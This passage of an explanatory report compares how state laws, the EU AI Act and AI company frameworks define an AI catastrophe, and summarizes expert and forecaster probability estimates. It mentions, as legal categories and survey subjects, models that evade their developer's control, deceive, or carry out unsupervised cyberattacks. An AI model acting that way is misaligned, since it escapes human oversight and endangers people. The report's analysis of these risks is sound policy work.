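| $1 billion or 50 deaths | $20 million | Counts, by cost | Counts, by both |
| $100 billion or 50 deaths | $2 billion | Does not count | Counts, by deaths |
| $100 billion or one million deaths | $100,000 | Does not count | Does not count |

These ratios are not exchange rates, because a threshold such as "$1 billion or 50 deaths" counts an event only if it reaches one of the two numbers on its own. With an exchange rate of $20 million per death, the losses would add up, and 25 deaths plus $500 million in damage would be as bad as 50 deaths. Under the "or" rule, an event with those losses does not count. The two numbers may also serve separate purposes. The dollar threshold, for example, may be meant to include attacks on infrastructure that cost a great deal but kill few people.

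The ratio shows which condition an event meets first as it grows. The grid attack causes $125 million of damage per death. Because this is more than $20 million, a growing attack of this kind would reach the dollar threshold first under the first pair, after 8 deaths. Under the second pair, it would reach 50 deaths first, at $6.25 billion of damage, and under the third, it would reach $100 billion first, after 800 deaths. Even the outbreak, at $250,000 per death, would reach $100 billion at 400,000 deaths, before causing a million. The million-death condition comes first only in events with less than $100,000 of damage per death, so a definition that seems to be about mass death would often depend on financial damage.

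Regulators convert small risks of death into money using a figure that economists call the value of a statistical life or the value of preventing a fatality. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn, put the figure at about £1.65 million in 2008, or roughly $3 million at the time. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff gives the usual explanation that the figure is the combined value to a very large number of people of a small reduction in risk, rather than a price on a life. If a million people would each pay £1.65 to lower their chance of dying by one in a million, they would together pay £1.65 million and prevent one death on average.

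The first pair of thresholds implies nearly seven times that $3 million per death, the second more than 600 times, and the third about a thirtieth. An up-to-date British figure would be higher, which would narrow the first two gaps and widen the third. The comparison checks whether a pair of thresholds is lopsided, and the second and third pairs clearly are, in opposite directions. It doesn't measure how bad a catastrophe is. Wolff asks whether the value should be the same for risks of different magnitudes, and what people would pay to reduce their risk of death by one in a million reveals little about how bad it would be to lose a million lives at once.

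### A regulator's limit for large accidents

Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare developers' AI risk estimates with tolerance thresholds set in advance. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) already has such a threshold for industrial accidents. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to the surrounding population just tolerable after improvements. HSE still relies on the document's framework, and said in June 2025 that it was moving it to web pages without intending to change its principles.

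The criterion limits a single point on the F-N curve by requiring *F*(50) to be no higher than 0.02%. A's *F*(50) is 1%, which is 50 times the limit. B's is 1/200 of the limit, and C meets the criterion because it never kills 50 people at once. C may still break HSE's limit on the risk of death that an activity imposes on any one member of the public, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. If C's yearly victim always comes from the same 1,000 people, each of them has a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. If the risk were spread evenly over the population of Britain, each person's risk would be less than 1 in 60 million.

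HSE describes its criteria as guidelines and says the 50-death figure applies directly only to major industrial installations. The figure may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so applying it to AI is only illustrative.

To judge accidents of other sizes, a regulator can draw a line through the 50-death point. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the line's general formula as a constant divided by *N*^*s*, where *s* is the steepness of the line. If *s* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, which the textbook calls risk neutral; if *s* is 2, it has to be 100 times rarer, which is risk averse. The withdrawn HSE guidance assumed a steepness of 1, so its limit is *F*(*N*) = 0.01/*N*. Frequency times deaths is then the same at every point on the line, as Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines*,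 and for HSE's criterion it is 0.01 deaths a year. A line with a steepness of 2 through the same 50-death point is *F*(*N*) = 0.5/*N*².

| System | Limit with *s* = 1 | Times over | Limit with *s* = 2 | Times over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (1 death) | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| A (100 deaths) | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 200 |
| B (1,000,000 deaths) | 1 in 100 million | 100 | 1 in 2 trillion | 2 million |

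The three systems tie again on the neutral line. On the steeper line, B is by far the worst, although its accident is so unlikely that B comfortably meets the original 50-death limit.

### Should large accidents count for more?

The choice between the two lines depends on whether a million deaths at once are worse than a million deaths one at a time. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines *catastrophe aversion* as preferring, between two risks with the same expected deaths, the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. A catastrophe-averse person prefers C to A and A to B.

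The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for aversion to large losses with a thought experiment about three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths. One kills 200 people for certain, one has a 50% chance of killing 400, and one has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would give priority to the last. He thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would be much more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200. One plausible reason is that the survivors could not keep hospitals, farms and courts running, so many more people would die. An estimate with a long enough consequence period already includes those later deaths in the expected loss, so they don't justify giving large losses extra weight.

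The timing of deaths may also affect the measured loss. In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic compare population losses over time and question many researchers' view that people are biased when they react more strongly to accidents that kill many at once. If 100 people die today, they lose 450 more years of life in total than if ten die today and ten more die each year for the next nine years.

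The most direct argument against catastrophe aversion is that each victim loses the same thing however many others die. With a fixed budget, a regulator that spends more per life on preventing large accidents will save fewer people on average. Sharing a risk can even be better for the people who face it. Rheinberger and Treich cite the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they fly together or separately, but if they fly together, almost certainly none of them will be left to grieve for the others.

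Of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show a preference for the more catastrophic option, three show aversion to it and three are mixed, so they do not show that the public wants large accidents to count for more. In one of these studies, at least 70% of people preferred a gamble that might kill nobody to an option in which a fixed number of people were certain to die. But wording makes a large difference. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 78% chose the gamble when the question described the outcomes as deaths, and 72% chose the certain option when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. The survey questions were also hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people, so they are poor evidence about a risk like B.

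HSE also commissioned research on the related question of whether to value some deaths more highly because people dread the cause. In one of the studies in *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), 78 people in focus groups showed clear dread of murder, train accidents, fires in public places and drowning. The low chance of dying in some of these ways roughly offset the dread, and the researchers recommended a single value of £1.38 million, in 2004 prices, for all the causes they studied. In later guidance for chemical sites, HSE similarly told inspectors that research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and that expected deaths should guide their judgement.

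In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) object to limit lines of any steepness because they can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. HSE's criterion with a steepness of 1 can produce such a result, because it checks each accident size separately and doesn't add up the expected losses. A plant that could only have accidents with exactly 50 deaths, at a rate of one in 4,000 years, would fail, with an expected loss of 0.0125 deaths a year. A plant whose curve touches the line at every size from one death to a million would pass, with an expected loss of 0.144 deaths a year, more than 11 times as high.

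Evans and Verlander prefer to minimize expected *disutility*, or average harm, given by Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ), where *u*(*x*) is how bad an accident with *x* deaths is. If *u*(*x*) = *x*, the rule is neutral. It gives the expected loss, and A, B and C tie. If *u*(*x*) = *x*^1.2, the rule is mildly averse to large accidents, and C scores 1, A about 2.5 and B about 15.8. A regulator using the averse rule would remove B before 15 copies of C, although removing the copies would save 15 lives every year and removing B would save one on average.

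## What laws and company policies count as a catastrophe

The thresholds of $1 billion or 50 deaths in the previous section come from American state law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models that uses these thresholds and sets conditions on how the harm must come about. Those conditions can exclude events far above either number. European law sets no numbers, and AI companies' policies range from setting a threshold of thousands of deaths to giving no figure.

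### One definition in three states

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, gives its definition of "catastrophic risk". It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a large enough loss. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Either the number of people killed or seriously injured has to exceed 50, or the property damaged or lost has to be worth more than $1 billion. The loss also has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

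- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so an attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 would pass the threshold. Deaths and financial damage don't seem to be combined, so an attack with 45 deaths, no injuries and $900 million in damage would fall short on both. An earlier draft of the bill, summarized by a California State Assembly committee, set a higher threshold of more than 100 people.

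SB 53 sets a weaker causal test than the one for the invented assistant in the first section. A material contribution is enough, so an attack could count even if the attackers would probably have succeeded without the model. The law does not define "materially", so a developer and a prosecutor could easily disagree about whether saving an attacker two weeks of work qualifies.

SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation that used a frontier model and killed thousands of people would not count. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

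The remaining exclusion works like a baseline for marginal risk. It covers information that a model gives out if people can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a public source "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. The five companies with equally useful assistants in the first section therefore could not rely on this exclusion by pointing to one another's assistants. They could rely on it only if a textbook or website offered much the same information.

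New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments aligning it with California's law in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same thresholds, list of conduct and three exclusions from catastrophic risk. New York's act also excludes falls in share value, as did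 a version of the Illinois bill from shortly before enactment. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although some duties in Illinois start a year later.

Under New York's act, a large developer can still argue that another person, organization or factor was responsible for the harm. If attackers used its model, the developer would presumably blame them.

All three laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, a much wider category than catastrophes. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, so one injured person can be enough. It also includes some deception by a model, even if nobody is harmed, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Starting in 2027, California must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it reviews, so the number of incidents in that summary will not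 be a count of catastrophes.

The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risk rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy. Those harms fall outside its scope, however many victims there are, unless they result from one of the listed kinds of conduct.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

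The EU AI Act defines *systemic risk* as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

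A developer can show that it complies with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for managing risk (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The Code names four categories of risk for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers set their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable.

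Harmful manipulation has no counterpart on the American list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's obligations under the Code and SB 53, includes influence operations and election interference in this category. A model that swung an election by deceiving voters could create a systemic risk in Europe but would probably not create a catastrophic risk in California, because swinging an election need not kill anyone or destroy property.

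### Company definitions

OpenAI uses two definitions. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* instead includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

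The thresholds differ by a factor of at least 40 for deaths and 200 for money, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers need to know which one it is using when it says a risk is acceptable. The Governance Framework also differs from SB 53. It does not count serious injuries toward the threshold of 50, but it introduces the threshold with "including", so other kinds of severe harm could also qualify.

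The two documents cover different causes too. The Preparedness Framework counts a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A large harm that builds slowly and that society could reverse would fail the last condition. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that under this version OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. The Governance Framework brings manipulation back as a category of risk, but OpenAI says there that its approach to assessing manipulation is at an early stage and that it currently estimates severity and probability only for the other three categories.

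When OpenAI (2026) announced the Governance Framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the old version, and placed a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews on 18 November, but the company does not appear to have published a replacement framework by then, so the April 2025 definition seems to be the current one.

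The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does not quantify severe harm. It describes "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. The levels cover areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research.

Anthropic's risk reports use "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, apart from any statutory definition. Its first safety policy, from 2023, was more specific. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, and required that the model had directly caused the harm and that the harm would not have occurred without it. The plain meaning has an advantage over the American statutes, because Anthropic cannot dismiss a disaster for happening in a way that isn't on a list. But it gives outsiders no threshold for checking the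 company's ratings, and some of the reviewers of those ratings had to define severe harm themselves. The three state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that uses the term in another sense has good reason to say so.

The table compares the definitions.

| Definition | Severity threshold | Single incident? | Causal contribution | Listed causes | Exclusions |
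|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | Material contribution | Expert-level weapons help; unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; evading control | Information public elsewhere; lawful federal activity; harm with other software if the model did not materially contribute; falls in share value |
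| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Significant impact on the EU market; no number | No | Risk specific to the most advanced capabilities | Four named categories; others possible | Risks that weaker models pose equally |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not specified | Not specified in the definition of severe harm | Categories that meet five conditions | Risks that fail any of the five |
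| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damages or losses | Yes, for that threshold | Material contribution, for that threshold | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | None in the definition |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm"; no number | Not specified | Capability that raises the risk | Critical capability levels in several areas | None in the definition |
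| Anthropic's risk reports | Plain meaning; no number | Not specified | Varies with the risk under assessment | Varies with the risk under assessment | Varies with the risk under assessment |

### Three test cases

Suppose a frontier model gives a group expert-level help, and the group then releases a toxic chemical in a railway station and kills 60 people. This is a catastrophe under the three state laws, unless the group could have found much the same information in a public source other than an AI model. The attack also passes the threshold in OpenAI's Governance Framework, but it is far below the one in the Preparedness Framework.

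If the model had helped the group build an ordinary bomb instead, the same 60 deaths would not count under the state laws. Conventional explosives are not on the list of weapons, and the model neither acted without supervision nor escaped anyone's control.

A cyberattack that kills 60 hospital patients is harder to classify, because the state laws cover cyberattacks only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If the attackers direct the model at every step, the deaths do not count. If they name a target and leave the model to work alone for a week, the answer depends on whether choosing the target is meaningful oversight, which the laws do not settle. The same problem affects the power grid attack in the first section. If every attacker supervised the model closely, a correct estimate of 0.2 percentage points for such attacks would add nothing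 to "catastrophic risk" in California. OpenAI's Governance Framework is broader here, since it covers models that make it easier for people to carry out large cyberattacks.

Suppose an AI medical assistant recommends wrong doses in 60 hospitals over a year, each time for a different reason, and 60 patients die. The state laws do not count these deaths because they do not arise from a single incident. If one software flaw caused all 60, a lawyer could argue that the flaw was the incident, because the laws do not define that word. But this argument would not help much, even if ten thousand patients died, because giving bad medical advice is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. A doctor who killed a patient through the same carelessness might be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on the list, rather than murder.

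Ten thousand deaths would reach the Preparedness Framework's numerical threshold even if they occurred in separate incidents, but the risk would still have to meet the framework's other conditions. Even with 60 deaths, it is unclear whether the case meets the European definition. A flaw that reaches many hospitals through one model fits the idea of a risk that spreads at scale. But dosing errors also occur with much simpler software, so the risk may not be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

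Finally, suppose a frontier model acting without supervision attacks a payment network and stops it for three days. Shops and banks lose $5 billion in business, but nobody is hurt, and the equipment and records are intact. The state laws list this conduct, and the loss is five times their threshold. It is unclear whether lost business counts as "damage to, or loss of, property". The laws define property as tangible or intangible, which could include data or contract rights, but they do not mention lost income.

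The history of the California bill supports arguments on both sides. The earlier draft with the threshold of 100 people covered "damage to rights in money or property". A later California State Assembly analysis has the narrower wording that became law. A court could infer that the legislature wanted to leave out purely financial losses, or it could reason that the legislature would not then have included intangible property. If the $5 billion were instead a fall in the banks' share prices, the law would clearly exclude it.

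If the payment network had stopped because an AI company's own servers failed, the state laws would not count the outage on any reading of "property", since no model would have attacked anything or escaped control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to economic damage, which surely includes lost business, but a $5 billion loss is far below its threshold. The Governance Framework's phrase "property damages or losses" could mean losses of property or losses of any kind.

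| Definition | Chemical attack, 60 deaths | 60 unconnected deaths | $5 billion outage from an unsupervised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Counts, unless the information was public elsewhere | Does not count | Open: "property" may not include lost business |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Open: no number | Open: may not be specific to advanced capabilities | Open: no number |
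| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Too few deaths | Too few deaths | Too little damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Counts | Below the threshold for one incident; otherwise open | Open: "losses" is ambiguous |
| Google DeepMind; Anthropic | Open: no number | Open: no number | Open: no number |

A lower threshold would do little to close the gaps in the state laws. Lowering it from 50 people to ten would cover smaller chemical attacks, but it would still exclude the bomb and the hospital deaths.

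### How probable a catastrophe may be

A severity threshold determines which events count as catastrophes but sets no limit on how probable they can be. A chemical attack that kills 60 people is equally a catastrophe whether a model has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten chance each year of helping to cause it. Britain's limit for industrial accidents, by contrast, sets a maximum frequency for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

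The closest SB 53 comes to stating a probability is the phrase "foreseeable and material", which presumably excludes very remote risks. It doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count as material, or over what period to calculate that probability. A developer could reasonably consider a 0.5% risk per year immaterial but consider the same risk material over 25 years, when it adds up to nearly 12%.

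The law mostly lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they reduce the risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. But these provisions set no maximum risk, so a developer with a lax framework could apparently comply by describing it honestly and following it. A New York State Senate bill from May 2026 would set minimum standards to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and regulators would have to decide what level is unreasonable.

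OpenAI's Governance Framework takes the same approach to the company's own decisions. The company considers the scale and probability of the remaining harm and does not deploy a model if the risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it gives no maximum probability. It uses capability tiers instead. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising as other companies' models improve. A tier describes what a model could help someone do, but the chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to try and how well the safeguards work.

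Stelling and colleagues looked for explicit limits in the frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria concerned *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk a company will accept. They think a company should express this as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining it. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, either in numbers or in words. Across all 65 criteria, scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

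These scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may manage risk better or worse than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. They argue that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily examine that level. An explicit limit also shows when a company relaxes its standards. A company could object that nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster well enough to compare it with a limit, which is a serious objection to a precise figure but a weaker one to having any limit.

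Since the assessment, Anthropic has moved to version 3.0 of its safety policy, and OpenAI has added the Governance Framework and begun to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, so the scores for those two companies may be out of date. But OpenAI's newer document has the weakness on risk tolerance that Stelling and colleagues described, since it refers to "acceptable levels" of risk without giving a number.

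## Estimates from expert surveys and forecasters

The American state laws set thresholds for deaths and damage but give no probability of reaching them. Several research groups have asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely an AI catastrophe is, but each group defined catastrophe differently.

### A major harm event by 2050

The 62% chance of major AI harm in the first section comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly to track changes in their views. The panel has 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). FRI also surveys members of the public and *superforecasters*, people whom earlier research found to be unusually accurate at forecasting events a year or two ahead, such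 as foreign elections.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. A crash of an AI-controlled airliner that killed 60 people would presumably count, but it would probably not be a catastrophe under California's law, which requires one of the kinds of conduct it lists. The question leaves out injuries and political harms, and its thresholds for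 deaths and financial losses are lopsided, with a ratio of $2 billion per death.

FRI also asked about timing. If a major harm event does occur by 2050, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these by the medians gives rough probabilities for the earlier dates:

| Group | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
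| Experts | about 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | about 18% | 35% | 70% |

These estimates are only rough because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of an event by 2050 at 20%, 62% and 90%, and the chance that it happens by 2035, if it happens by 2050, at 90%, 50% and 10%. The medians are 62% and 50%, which multiply to 31%. But the experts' own probabilities for 2035 are 18%, 31% and 9%, with a median of 18%. Multiplying the medians gives the correct median if the experts who think the event is more likely also expect it sooner. That seems plausible here, but the medians alone don't show whether it is true.

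In the same survey, FRI asked about a much larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked for separate answers for a world with slow AI progress up to 2030, where AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and one with rapid progress, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

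| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel that gives a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 gives a 1% to 5% chance of a catastrophe on this scale by the same date. Most of the difference must come from the threshold, which is 50 deaths (or the financial equivalent) for the major harm event and some 800 million deaths for the catastrophe. FRI says rapid progress increases the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

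FRI avoided the problem with medians when it calculated AI's share of the total risk. It divided each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same person's probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median of those shares. The median share among experts was about two-thirds if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about a shorter period and a wider range of harms. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see the panel's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and repeating the questions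 helps clear up disagreements caused by misreading a definition. But agreement in the third round is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have never seen each other's answers.

For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected over five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm. Harms at the top level included more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or more, several countries without power, global democratic collapse and a total surveillance state.

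The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short to avoid anchoring the experts on particular numbers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

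The panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and for five under pragmatic mitigations. These are the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
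| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the whole panel might be from the truth. The samples are also smaller than the headline number of 272 suggests, because experts estimated severity only for risks in their own fields. Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stay above 10% with mitigations, at 12%, but only 34 people claimed expertise in it. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

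The risks also overlap. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the 18 probabilities can't be added. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one of the risks turns catastrophic. If all 18 were independent and each had a 10% probability, that chance would be 85%. If the same few disasters accounted for most of the probabilities, it might be little more than the 21.5% for the highest-rated risk.

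Most importantly, Saeri and colleagues warn that the descriptions, or *anchors*, that define the same level of severity may not be equally bad. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, shares a level with one million deaths but might be closer in severity to 100 million. Experts may also have had different kinds of harm in mind. Someone who rated false information as potentially catastrophic may have been thinking of a global breakdown of trust in which few people die, which is also on the top level. The 12.8% for false information is therefore not the probability that it will cause a million deaths.

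Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial anchor at $10 billion. After a pilot with six people, they raised it to $100 billion, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. The level below still ended at $10 billion, so the scale has no place for a loss of $50 billion. They acknowledge that small changes in the anchors could move some risks across the 10% line. With the original anchor, more than 18 risks would probably have been above that line.

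One of the 24 risks was AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could be harmed. None of the ten areas of harm covered this, so the researchers told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which many found difficult. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and caution against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. Yet their statement that all 24 risks had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe seems to include it. They also say that the study probably undercounts harm to animals, which the scale covers only through damage to species and ecosystems.

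The scale did not specify a baseline either, and one expert asked whether to rate absolute or marginal harm. The expert gave the example of a statistical estimate of kidney function that rates some groups of patients as healthier than they are, so fewer of them receive transplants and more die waiting. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance would not cover, the marginal harm could be far smaller than the absolute harm.

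Short summaries omit some of these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as "an event" with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilization-scale intangible harm. The study's scale does not require a single event, so gradual harm such as rising inequality can also reach the top level.

### Earlier forecasts

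FRI had asked about AI catastrophes before, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director says his team spent about six months writing definitions, because in earlier work "risk from AI" could mean anything from annoyance to human extinction. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams of similar people, in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally after seeing other teams' forecasts.

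The tournament had separate questions for catastrophe, in which AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years, and extinction, in which AI reduces the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, gives the median forecasts:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
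| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

An estimate for catastrophe can't be converted into one for extinction by a constant factor, because the ratio between them changes with the time horizon. The superforecasters thought catastrophe was 100 times as likely as extinction by 2030, but less than six times as likely by 2100. Neither question covers a world in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future.

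The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was low in large part because they doubted that very advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, up from 0.225% for the same people without the assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The follow-up survey did not define extinction in detail, so the different wording could explain part of the change.

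The 2026 estimates for catastrophe are no higher than those from 2022. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 without assuming anything about the speed of progress. In 2026, the LEAP experts gave 5% and 10%, even when FRI told them to assume rapid progress. The two panels had different members, and the tournament had only 30 AI experts, so this does not show that experts have become less worried.

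In October 2024, members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a combined estimate of about 10% for the probability that AI would cause more than a million direct deaths in at least one of the next ten years. This threshold is between those of the two FRI surveys. A disaster that killed 700,000 people in each of two years would not count, and neither would indirect deaths.

One of them showed the calculation. This forecaster gave a 40% chance to artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, within ten years. The chance of a million deaths in one year would be 70% with it and 20% without it, so the total is

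0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%.

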